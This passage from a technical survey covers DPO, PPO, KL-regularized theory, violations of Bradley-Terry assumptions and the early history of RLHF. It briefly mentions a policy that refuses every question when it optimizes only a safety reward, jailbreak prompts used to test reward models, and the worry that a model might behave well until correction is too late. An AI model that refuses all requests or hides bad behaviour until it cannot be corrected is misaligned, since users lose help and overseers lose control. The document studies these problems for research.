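Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided both the preference labels and the true reward. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence. It also beat PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. PPO had the true reward in that case, so its shortfall must have come from optimization. Ziegler's team had found a similar shortfall in 2019, and it shrank with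 longer training. The result is good evidence that DPO is easier to optimize, but it doesn't show how a well-tuned PPO run would have compared.

On TL;DR summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. Human volunteers who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary in 58% of 272 judgments. On CNN/Daily Mail articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, while PPO beat them 26% of the time.

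On the third task, which used Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO did about as well as picking the best of 128 responses with a reward model. The researchers used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO because they couldn't get a publicly available PPO policy to do better than the untrained base model.

### What the equivalence assumes

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function can be written as β log(π/ρ) for some policy π, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither the choices nor the optimal policy. The proof assumes that π can be any probability distribution. Under that assumption, and if reinforcement learning reaches the exact optimum, fitting a reward and then a policy gives the same result as DPO.

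Real networks are more limited, and some things are easier to learn as a reward than as a policy. A small network can learn to tell whether a text is cheerful, but a policy has to give the right probability to every next word of a cheerful text. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) suggest that this favors separate reward models, because the number of comparisons needed depends on the complexity of the reward and not of the policy. Swamy and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Of the several explanations they considered for the success of two-stage training, they found most support for the idea that judging is often simpler than generating, so learning a reward model first narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward function.

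The equivalence also requires the implicit reward to be accurate for every possible response. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call this requirement unrealistic, because supervised learning can only make the reward accurate on average over responses like those in the data. In the worked example above, suppose the policy gave the winner a log-probability of −44 and the loser −50. The margin would still be 0.8 and the loss still 0.371, but the winner would be only about 1/55 as likely as under the reference policy. The loss doesn't depend on which other texts gained the missing probability.

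Song and colleagues turn this into a counterexample with three responses, one of which the reference policy never gives. Suppose the implicit rewards of the other two are both too low by 0.05. With β = 0.1, their probabilities are multiplied by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, and the remaining 39% of the probability goes to the third response. The DPO loss is the same as for the optimal policy, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite.

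They prove that DPO's loss in penalized reward is at most on the order of C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference policy's responses. C is the largest factor by which any policy could raise the probability of any response relative to the reference policy. C is finite because a language model gives every text some probability, but it is at least 10¹¹² for 24-token continuations with GPT-2's vocabulary.

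A policy trained by reinforcement learning gets a similar bound with a smaller constant. Its KL penalty is computed on its own responses, so the penalty rises when probability shifts to strange texts. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β, and C only has to cover policies within that distance. This constant can still be large, because a limit on the KL divergence allows a few responses to become far more likely. Song and colleagues call this method "online", but it only collects new responses, and the reward model is still fitted to a fixed set of comparisons.

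Other researchers had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. This can be the right thing to do, even though it looks like a fault. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Labelers compare only the first two and prefer the second. Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the third must be better still. A policy that learns this might give the three responses probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, making both compared responses less likely and the best one more likely. If the responses had no features in common, the comparison would not help move the freed probability to a good response.

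Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled samples from the policy. They tested it on TL;DR with Pythia models, averaging three runs and using GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
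| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

HyPO drifted less than DPO and wrote better summaries. The gains were smaller for a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, the length-adjusted win rate was 30.7% for HyPO, 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model. On the chat test MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

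### PPO and DPO in later comparisons

Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rates on TL;DR are still below published results for PPO. This reverses the order Rafailov's team found on the same dataset, which suggests the outcome depends heavily on how well each method is implemented.

Two other studies from 2024 also favored online methods. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for why online training did better in their experiments, and concluded that sampling from the current policy was indispensable. The policies they trained offline were better at telling which of two responses people preferred but worse at writing good ones. Xu and colleagues also got better results from PPO than from DPO. They argued that every policy PPO can produce also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some undesirable policies minimize that loss and can't be produced by PPO. Their example of such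 a policy requires labelers who never disagree, which under the Bradley-Terry model means infinite reward gaps. Song and colleagues' counterexample works with bounded rewards.

Meta came to a different conclusion for its Llama 3 models. According to its 2024 report, DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better. But Meta ran DPO in six rounds, each with new comparisons of responses from its latest models. A team can thus choose its loss function separately from its data, and can use DPO without relying on old responses.

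### Putting the penalty into the goal

In their early 2023 analysis, Zhu and colleagues judged a policy by expected reward alone, so the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring response. Xiong and colleagues objected that nobody wants such a policy in practice. For instance, a policy that only maximizes a safety reward tends to refuse every question. Xiong and colleagues made the KL penalty part of the goal, so the best policy is π\*, which still varies its responses.

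At first, the penalty changed what theorists aimed for but not how many comparisons they needed. With d features, Xiong and colleagues' online method gets within ε of the best penalized reward after about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, as it would without the penalty.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that this was too pessimistic. The reason follows from an identity for the penalized reward: a policy's shortfall equals β KL(π, π\*). If the fitted reward is wrong by Δ(x, y), the resulting policy is proportional to π\* exp(Δ/β). For small errors, working out the divergence gives

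$$\text{shortfall} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}[\Delta]}{2\beta}$$

The shortfall is proportional to the square of the error because π\* maximizes a smooth objective, so small changes to the policy barely lower its value. With a greedy policy, by contrast, a tiny error can cause a complete switch from the best response to the second best. The table shows the largest possible shortfall when a prompt has two responses, with each policy judged by its own objective.

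| Error in the estimated reward gap | Greedy policy | Penalized policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000125 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00000125 |

Estimation errors shrink like 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. The greedy policy's shortfall shrinks at the same rate, while the penalized policy's shrinks like 1/n. Reducing the shortfall to ε therefore takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/(βε) for the penalized policy and 1/ε² for the greedy one. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, these are 10,000 and 1,000,000, before multiplying by the factors they share.

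A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in the worst case, and that the advantage exists only when ε is smaller than β. The goal has also become easier, because π\* keeps some of the reference policy's flaws. Lowering β to remove them reduces the speedup.

### Labels from the current policy

Zhao and colleagues get the faster rate by collecting labels in two batches.

1. Labelers compare responses from the reference policy. The team fits a reward model and computes the best penalized policy for it.
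2. Labelers compare responses from this intermediate policy. The team refits the reward model to both batches and computes the final policy.

The first batch only has to be large enough to bring the reward error below about β for every response. Then no response is more than e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under the final policy as under the intermediate one, so the second batch covers the responses the final policy is likely to produce.

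The first batch needs about D²/β² comparisons and the second about 1/(βε), where D² is the largest ratio between the squared error on any single response and the average squared error on the reference policy's responses. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, each batch needs 10,000, leaving out the common factors. Poor coverage makes only the first batch larger, whereas in earlier results it multiplied the total number of comparisons. This is a theoretical argument for something close to the batched collection that Ziegler and colleagues recommended in 2019 for practical reasons.

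The guarantee depends on the reference policy covering every response reasonably well. Xiong and colleagues' online method avoids this assumption by choosing its comparisons more carefully. In each pair, one response comes from the best policy so far and the other from an "enhancer", a policy chosen to differ from the first in the directions where the reward is most uncertain, but by no more than the extra information justifies. Nobody can compute this uncertainty exactly for neural networks, so teams use rough substitutes for the enhancer, such as sampling at another temperature or taking the best of several responses. Anthropic's team used versions of the model saved at different points in training.

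Xiong and colleagues also tested how much new labels help, using a 3-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. A 13-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels in place of humans and was also used to score the results. Offline DPO trained on 77,000 fixed comparisons. Iterative DPO used the same total, but 52,000 of its comparisons came from new responses over three rounds. Rejection sampling optimization (RSO) used no new labels from the 13-billion-parameter model. Instead, it fits its own reward model to the fixed comparisons, uses that to select and label new responses, and runs DPO on them. A multi-step version approaches the optimal policy gradually, because direct sampling would reject nearly every response.

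| Method | New responses | New labels | Average score | Wins against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | no | no | 2.15 | |
| RSO | yes | no | 2.25 | 54% |
| Multi-step RSO | yes | no | 2.59 | 63% |
| Iterative DPO | yes | yes | 2.67 | 67% |

Iterative DPO did best, but multi-step RSO achieved about 85% of its improvement without any new labels. Most of the gain seems to come from training on better responses, and only a little from having the true judge evaluate them. Length may explain part of the remaining difference, since iterative DPO's answers were about 10% longer than those of the other two methods, which were nearly equal in length. The experiment is weaker evidence about human labelers, who are noisier than a reward model and whose judgments a fitted reward model may predict less well.

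In a larger test, three rounds of iterative DPO brought a 7-billion-parameter model to a 30.5% win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. Correcting for length lowered the rate to 24.2%, still well above offline DPO's. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the 13-billion-parameter reward model favored long answers.

### Exploring on purpose

A policy that samples only from itself can miss a kind of response it almost never writes. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses this by adding optimism to online DPO. Among the reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, an optimistic learner favors one under which the best policy would do very well. It then tries that policy and learns from the new labels whether it was right. Pessimism is more suitable for a fixed dataset, because no new labels will arrive to correct a mistake.

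The formula for the implicit reward makes optimism easy to add. The best penalized reward for a prompt, β log Z(x), equals any response's reward minus its implicit reward. We can set the average reward of the reference policy's responses to zero without affecting the comparisons. A policy that makes those responses less likely then implies a higher best penalized reward. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* therefore adds a small term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy. The paper describes this as the first practical online exploration method for language models with a proven limit on the number of comparisons, for general classes of models.

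That limit, like Zhao and colleagues' result, grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. If the range is 5, the factor e⁵ alone multiplies the number of comparisons by about 148. The researchers who proposed the optimistic method conjectured that this might be unavoidable. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) disproves the conjecture with SE-POPO, the first algorithm whose guarantee has no exponential factor of this kind. According to the paper, labelers often prefer one response almost unanimously. Under the Bradley-Terry model this implies a wide range of rewards, so the earlier guarantees are weak for realistic data.

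The paper also argues that the exponential factor reflects a real weakness of the earlier algorithms, not just a loose proof. Suppose a learner always compares its new responses with weak ones from the reference policy. Once the new responses win nearly every time, each comparison gives little information about the size of the gap, so the learner needs a huge number of labels to tell a very good response from a slightly better one. Comparing two strong responses directly would take far fewer labels, but a team can do that only if it keeps collecting comparisons as its policy improves.

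## When human choices do not fit the model

SE-POPO's guarantee, like most of the others, holds only if labelers choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If they don't, more comparisons still make the fitted reward more precise, but the reward may converge to something other than what people want.

### Four assumptions

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a process that produces Bradley-Terry choices. Each response has a true reward. A labeler misjudges each reward by a random error and picks the response that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same spread for every response, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Under the same conditions, sorting K responses by apparent reward produces Plackett-Luce rankings. Real labelers can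 depart from this process in four ways.

- They may not share one reward. Under the model, a labeler's choice on one prompt says nothing about the same person's errors on other prompts. If the people who pick the blunt answer to one question also tend to pick blunt answers to others, they have different tastes.
- Their preferences may not be transitive. The model requires more than a consistent order, because the odds have to multiply. If 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, then 84% should prefer A to C. A majority for C over A would be a cycle, but even a 75% majority for A over C would contradict the model.
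- Their errors may depend on more than the reward gap. One proof can be better than another by the same amount as one summary is better than another, but labelers will make more mistakes about the proofs.
- Other options may affect their choice. Suppose labelers are evenly split between an answer in prose and a list, and we add a second list that differs by one word. Plackett-Luce predicts that each will get a third of the choices. In reality, prose will probably keep about half, and the lists will share the rest. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. It matters for best-of-four choices, because samples from one model can be near-copies of each other.

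The exact shape of the error curve matters less. If the errors are normal, as the psychologist L. L. Thurstone assumed in 1927, the 84% in the second item becomes 85%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents Plackett-Luce as an extension motivated by violations of the Bradley-Terry assumptions, but Plackett-Luce also gives each response a single reward, so it shares those assumptions.

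### A cycle and a near tie

Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

By symmetry, the fitted rewards are all equal, and the model predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. More data can't correct this. The average loss stays at 0.693, although a model that could represent the cycle would reach 0.637. With equal rewards, the best policy under the KL penalty is the reference policy, so these comparisons have no effect on the policy.

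Now suppose 51% of people slightly prefer A to B, 49% strongly prefer B, and everyone always picks their favorite. The fitted reward is higher for A by log(51/49) ≈ 0.04. But if A is worth 0.1 more than B to each person in the majority, and B is worth 3 more than A to each person in the minority, then B is better on average by 0.49 × 3 − 0.51 × 0.1 ≈ 1.42. The comparisons record how many people prefer A, but not how strongly. If the reference policy gives the two responses equally often, even this small reward gap makes the optimal policy give A 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 88% of the time at β = 0.02.

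The result depends on people with weak preferences choosing as consistently as people with strong ones. If each person instead follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with a reward gap of 0.1 for people in the majority and 3 for those in the minority, the majority pick A only 52% of the time, while the minority pick B 95% of the time. B then wins 71% of all comparisons. Randomness in individual choices can therefore reveal something about how strongly people feel.

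### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found a general rule for what the fit does in such cases. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the labeler is or which instructions they followed. The rule uses the Borda count, named after an 18th-century French proponent of a voting system. For a response a among m responses, it is

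$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

where a response's comparison with itself counts as one half. This is the average probability that a beats a response picked at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the compared pairs are a uniform random sample, the data are unlimited and the reward can take any value, the fitted rewards put the responses in the order of their Borda counts.

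At the minimum of the logistic loss, the model predicts as many wins for each response as that response actually had. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the responses that won more often must have higher rewards.

Suppose 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
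| A | | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 0.30 | −0.93 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the fitted reward model gives B the highest reward. It predicts that 58% would choose B over A, but only 40% do. If labelers had compared only A and B, A would have received the higher reward, so C affects the result even though it is nobody's first choice. Choosing B is defensible, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. But a team would be mistaken to believe that its reward model follows the majority.

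Labelers could also manipulate this outcome. If the 60% falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average win rate against its rivals would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would come first.

The Borda count is also the average of a response's percentile in each person's own ranking, which explains why strong feelings get too little weight. In one hypothetical case, an assistant for college applicants is trained mostly on the preferences of high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US aid program for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grants out, which helps most users slightly but harms the few who need the money.

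A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. The options are numbered from 0 to 1, and everyone values an option below 0.8 at its number. Above 0.8, half the population values an option at twice its number and the other half values it at zero, so its average value still equals its number. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count, which gives the options at 0.9 and 0.4 the same score, although the average value of the first is more than twice that of the second.

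If people disagree only because of independent errors that have the same distribution for every response, the fitted order matches the order of average values. In general, though, no method can recover that order from comparisons alone. In the example with 51% and 49%, swapping which group feels strongly changes which response has the higher average value without changing the comparison data.

### Limiting the effect of unanimous choices

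Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the Bradley-Terry fit, which solve different parts of the problem. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, started from choices that are nearly certain. They write the goal of training as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$$

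where y comes from the policy being trained, y′ comes from the policy that generated the data, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, setting Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) leads to the same optimal policy as DPO or a reward model with reinforcement learning. But this function rises very steeply near certainty. Raising a win rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, and raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. At 100% the function is infinite, so the optimal policy never gives the losing response, no matter how large β is.

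Perfect records are common in real data because most pairs have a single label. Even a response that people prefer 80% of the time has about a 50% chance of winning its first three comparisons. A separate reward model provides some protection that DPO lacks, since in practice training doesn't push the reward model's rewards to infinity.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead sets Ψ(q) = q, so the policy maximizes its win rate. Its loss for a winner y_w and a loser y_l is

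$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At β = 0.1, training stops widening the gap between the winner and the loser once the ratio of their probabilities has grown by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the method on simple problems with a few actions, where it kept the policy closer to the reference than DPO did.

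IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry model, but it combines people's preferences in much the same way as methods that do. It scores each response by its average win rate against the responses in the data, which is a Borda count weighted by how often each rival appears. In the example with 60% and 40%, IPO would still favor B if the data contained all three responses equally often.

### Policies that win against any rival

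Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. They then look for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which wins at least half the time against any other policy. Such a policy always exists, because the search is a symmetric game in which two players each choose a policy and one player's gain is the other's loss. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

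In the three-group cycle, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. Suppose the first group grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each. Without a KL penalty, training on the fitted reward then makes the policy always give A, although 66% of people prefer C to A. The Nash policy gives A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the Nash policy better reflects a divided population and doesn't change abruptly when the groups change slightly.

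In the example with 60% and 40%, the Nash policy always gives A, because A beats both rivals. The 40% who like A least never get anything else. It also always gives A in the 51–49 example when people consistently pick their favorite. The Nash policy follows the majority, but it uses no more information about how strong people's preferences are than the Bradley-Terry fit does.

The method also takes more work, because each response needs an opponent. In the Nash-MD algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the initial one, and the predicted win rate against it is the reward. Its convergence proof assumes a separate adjustable probability for every response, which language models don't have. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* has the policy play against itself.

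*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses a preference model that represents each response separately as a vector and computes a score from the two vectors that changes sign when the responses swap places. In two dimensions, the score can be the product of the vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three vectors of equal length spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each response beats the next by the same margin, which is impossible if each response has a single reward.

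### Several rewards

Another approach is to fit a separate reward for each group of labelers. If nobody has recorded each labeler's group, the model has to infer it, and single pairwise comparisons may not contain enough information. Suppose half of the population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Complete rankings would distinguish the two cases, because nobody in the divided population ranks B first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identifying types of labelers in general requires rankings of at least three responses. Calculations of statistical efficiency leave out this advantage of K-wise data because they assume a single reward.

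Even when people are grouped correctly, someone has to decide how much each group counts. Training for the worst-off group protects minorities but lets a small group with unusual tastes determine the policy. Averaging rewards across people requires a common scale, which comparisons don't provide.

Siththaranjan and colleagues do not name the groups. Their reward model outputs a distribution of rewards for each response, with a wide spread where labelers seem to disagree. They tried it on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which labelers judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without giving the model the criterion used for each. They also tested the model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

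| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both, scored by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

These results are for a distribution over fixed reward levels. A version with normal distributions improved less, from 30.5% to 20.3%. The benefit came from scoring each response pessimistically, since the distributions alone did slightly worse than the standard model. But pessimistic scoring also lowers the score of any response that people disagree about, including one that a minority badly needs.

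### What a voting rule should satisfy

If fitting a reward is a kind of election, we can judge it by the axioms that social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, applies to voting rules. One axiom is that an option that beats every other option head-to-head should win. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), reward fitting violates this axiom for the same reason the Borda count does.

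In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied rewards that are weighted sums of features, as in Zhu and colleagues' theory. They showed that the Bradley-Terry fit can violate an even weaker axiom by ranking one response above another when every labeler prefers the second. This can happen because of the shared features, which mean that reducing the error on one pair can increase it on others. They designed rules that avoid the problem, but these rules consider only which response the majority prefers in each pair, not how large the majority is.

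The comparison with voting is limited because an election has a short, fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous number of responses, and training changes which ones it writes. The result of a voting rule that works well for a fixed list may therefore depend heavily on which responses the team happened to compare.

### How much average welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can be. They assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own, with rewards equal to these values multiplied by s. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the possible value. The key quantity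 is

$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

If a user would pick their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time, s is log 99, or about 4.6.

| Method | Distortion | At s = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least D(s) | at least 2.34 |
| Nash policy, with or without a KL limit | D(s) | 2.34 |
| Fitted reward or DPO, no KL limit | above D(s), at most D(s)² | between 2.34 and 5.50 |
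| Fitted reward or DPO, with a KL limit | grows exponentially with s | |

One example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 2.3% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining users value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong, but because the logistic curve flattens out, it shifts their choice probabilities only about 43 times as much. The majority's greater numbers offset this larger shift, so every pair splits 50–50. The comparisons therefore cannot distinguish A from the other responses, although its average value is 2.34 times that of any other.

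The KL limit makes things worse when the reference policy rarely gives the responses that labelers saw most. Suppose labelers compare A and B almost exclusively with a popular response C. At s = 4.6, let 96.5% of users value A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3.5% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. B beats C 4.4% of the time and A beats C 4.3% of the time, so B gets the higher reward. If the reference policy almost never gives C, the trained policy chooses mainly between A and B, and it favors B even though B's average value is 0.035 and A's is 0.21. In a direct comparison, A would beat B 71% of the time.

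These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires labelers to see responses very different from those the reference policy gives. When the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, Gölz and colleagues know only that the distortion can grow at least in proportion to s. A team that compares samples from its own starting model may therefore avoid the worst results. Nearly all the bounds still hold when the pairs come from rankings of several responses, so K-wise collection doesn't remove the problem. If some responses are paired more often than chance would predict, the distortion of the fitted reward can grow without limit. The analysis also treats one prompt at a time and judges a policy by its average value, which can be high even if a minority is treated badly.

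### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues defend the Bradley-Terry fit by arguing that a reward model only has to order responses correctly to pick the best one, so it doesn't need accurate choice probabilities. They replace the logistic curve with a weaker assumption, that labelers are more likely to choose correctly when the true gap between two responses is larger. They prove that, under this assumption, a model that agrees with nearly all the labels also orders most pairs correctly.

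This answers doubts about the shape of the error curve well, but it is weaker for policy training, which also depends on the gaps between rewards. It does not answer the objections about cycles and groups, because it assumes that a single true reward exists. Sun and colleagues also propose replacing the Bradley-Terry fit with a classifier that predicts whether a response won without using any information about its opponent. This classifier in effect estimates the response's average win rate, so with a divided population it too would order responses by something like the Borda count.

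How much the remaining objections matter depends on how often people's choices violate the assumptions. Published measurements are scarce, partly because of the usual datasets. If a prompt has only two responses, some pair of rewards fits any win rate perfectly, so the comparisons for that prompt can't contradict the model. Repeated votes on one pair don't help either. The 11–11 split that Gooding and Mansoor found on one pair of summaries is consistent with equal rewards, but two groups with opposite tastes could also produce it.

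Siththaranjan and colleagues found indirect evidence in Anthropic's data. They estimated how much of the variation in rewards is explained by the text of the responses, and attributed the rest to hidden context. The text explained 89% of the variation for helpfulness data, 77% for harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. When they modelled rewards with a different type of distribution, the figures were 63%, 53% and 41%. Both versions give the lowest share for the combined data, which mix two sets of instructions, but they differ too much for any single figure to be a reliable measure of disagreement.

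More recent tests have mostly used language models as judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looks for cycles in the choices of Llama 3 models on two public preference datasets. Labelers who follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly will also produce some cycles by chance, so a count of cycles needs a baseline. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that cycles in a model's pooled choices can come from several orderings that are each consistent. These results matter more as language models replace paid labelers, but they don't show how often people's choices form cycles.

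Theorists are also working out which kinds of data violate the model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) identifies when a Bradley-Terry model can represent a set of preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) says that how DPO is affected when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails has been less studied. It cites work that separates the error caused by cycles in pooled preferences from other errors.

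Researchers could test the model directly by having many labelers rank the same few responses to each prompt. They could then check whether majorities form cycles, whether the odds multiply as the model requires, and whether the same people keep disagreeing in the same way. This would be expensive, but collecting one label per pair, as Stiennon and colleagues usually did, makes sense only if labelers mostly want the same thing.

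## Why safety researchers did this work, and the dispute over its effects

Some of the people who developed this method expected it to run into problems like these. They worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and saw training on human comparisons as a first step. Others who share their concern about dangerous AI have since argued that the work did more harm than good, mainly because it helped make chatbots a commercial success.

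### The reasons given at the time

Ziegler and colleagues ended their 2019 paper by calling the work important for both capability and safety. On capability, they argued that supervised training can't correct the mistakes a model makes when it continues its own text, and that formulas such as ROUGE are too crude to train on. In dialogue, even defining the goal is hard without a person taking part.

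Safety researchers had in mind three proposals from 2018 for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. All three require people and models to communicate.

- Amplification: a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has a model answer them and combines the answers. The next model learns to give the combined answer directly.
- Debate: two models argue for different answers, and a person decides which made the better case.
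- Recursive reward modeling: people train models on tasks they can judge, then use those models to help them judge harder tasks.

Ziegler and colleagues did not think the language models of 2019 were ready for these tasks in full. OpenAI added in its announcement that learning a reward from people lets training include criteria such as "don't lie".

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues wrote that when a summarizer makes up facts, the errors are easy to spot and do little harm. Their longer-term worry was about more powerful systems, which they expected to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

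Christiano (2023) gave the fullest account of the motives in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay he posted two months after ChatGPT's release. He had long thought that the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to evaluate a model's actions and train it on the evaluations. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought that learning from expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took no interest in these problems. He wanted to show that it was practical so that people would start working on fixes.

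Earlier documents support this account, which was written after the fact and could be self-serving. Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, also co-wrote the amplification and debate proposals. Jan Leike, who had worked with them on the Atari experiments, led the third proposal.

### People, companies and public data

Christiano dates his first post on the subject to 2015. When he joined OpenAI full time in 2017, he considered starting with simulated feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. That year, a prototype with an older kind of language model did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team, which produced the 2019 paper. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and led the 2020 work on summaries. Ryan Lowe led the effort to use the method in OpenAI's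 products, and that effort became InstructGPT.

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and was at the Alignment Research Center by that December, when Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. Leike took over the team at OpenAI. Amodei and Tom Brown, another author of the 2019 paper, helped found Anthropic that year. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, the three companies that led the early work on assistants, had all employed authors of the same paper, which makes it harder to tell whether the method would have spread without them.

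Scale AI supplied the labels in 2019. The following year, Stiennon's team used two labeling companies, Scale AI and Lionbridge. Published label counts for the 2019 project understate the labeling work because they leave out the benchmark questions and the discarded answers of labelers who performed poorly. Ziegler and colleagues say that this extra work could easily exceed the labeling needed for a short training run.

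The 2019 team released some of its labels and code for offline training, but the code worked only with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, about a sixth the size of the model in the main experiments. Outsiders could therefore run the procedure but not repeat the main results. The comparisons released in 2020 were more useful. Gooding and Mansoor used them to study disagreement among labelers, and the TL;DR task became a standard test for new methods, including direct preference optimization. Researchers who couldn't afford thousands of hours of labeling could then work on the problem.

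From 2023, statisticians and learning theorists such as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao applied tools from the study of rankings and bandits to learning from human comparisons, which the OpenAI papers had studied experimentally. The theorists mostly proved bounds on how close a policy comes to the best one under the reward that explains labelers' choices, whereas Christiano, a safety researcher, worried about cases in which that reward is the wrong target.

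### Did it speed up AI?

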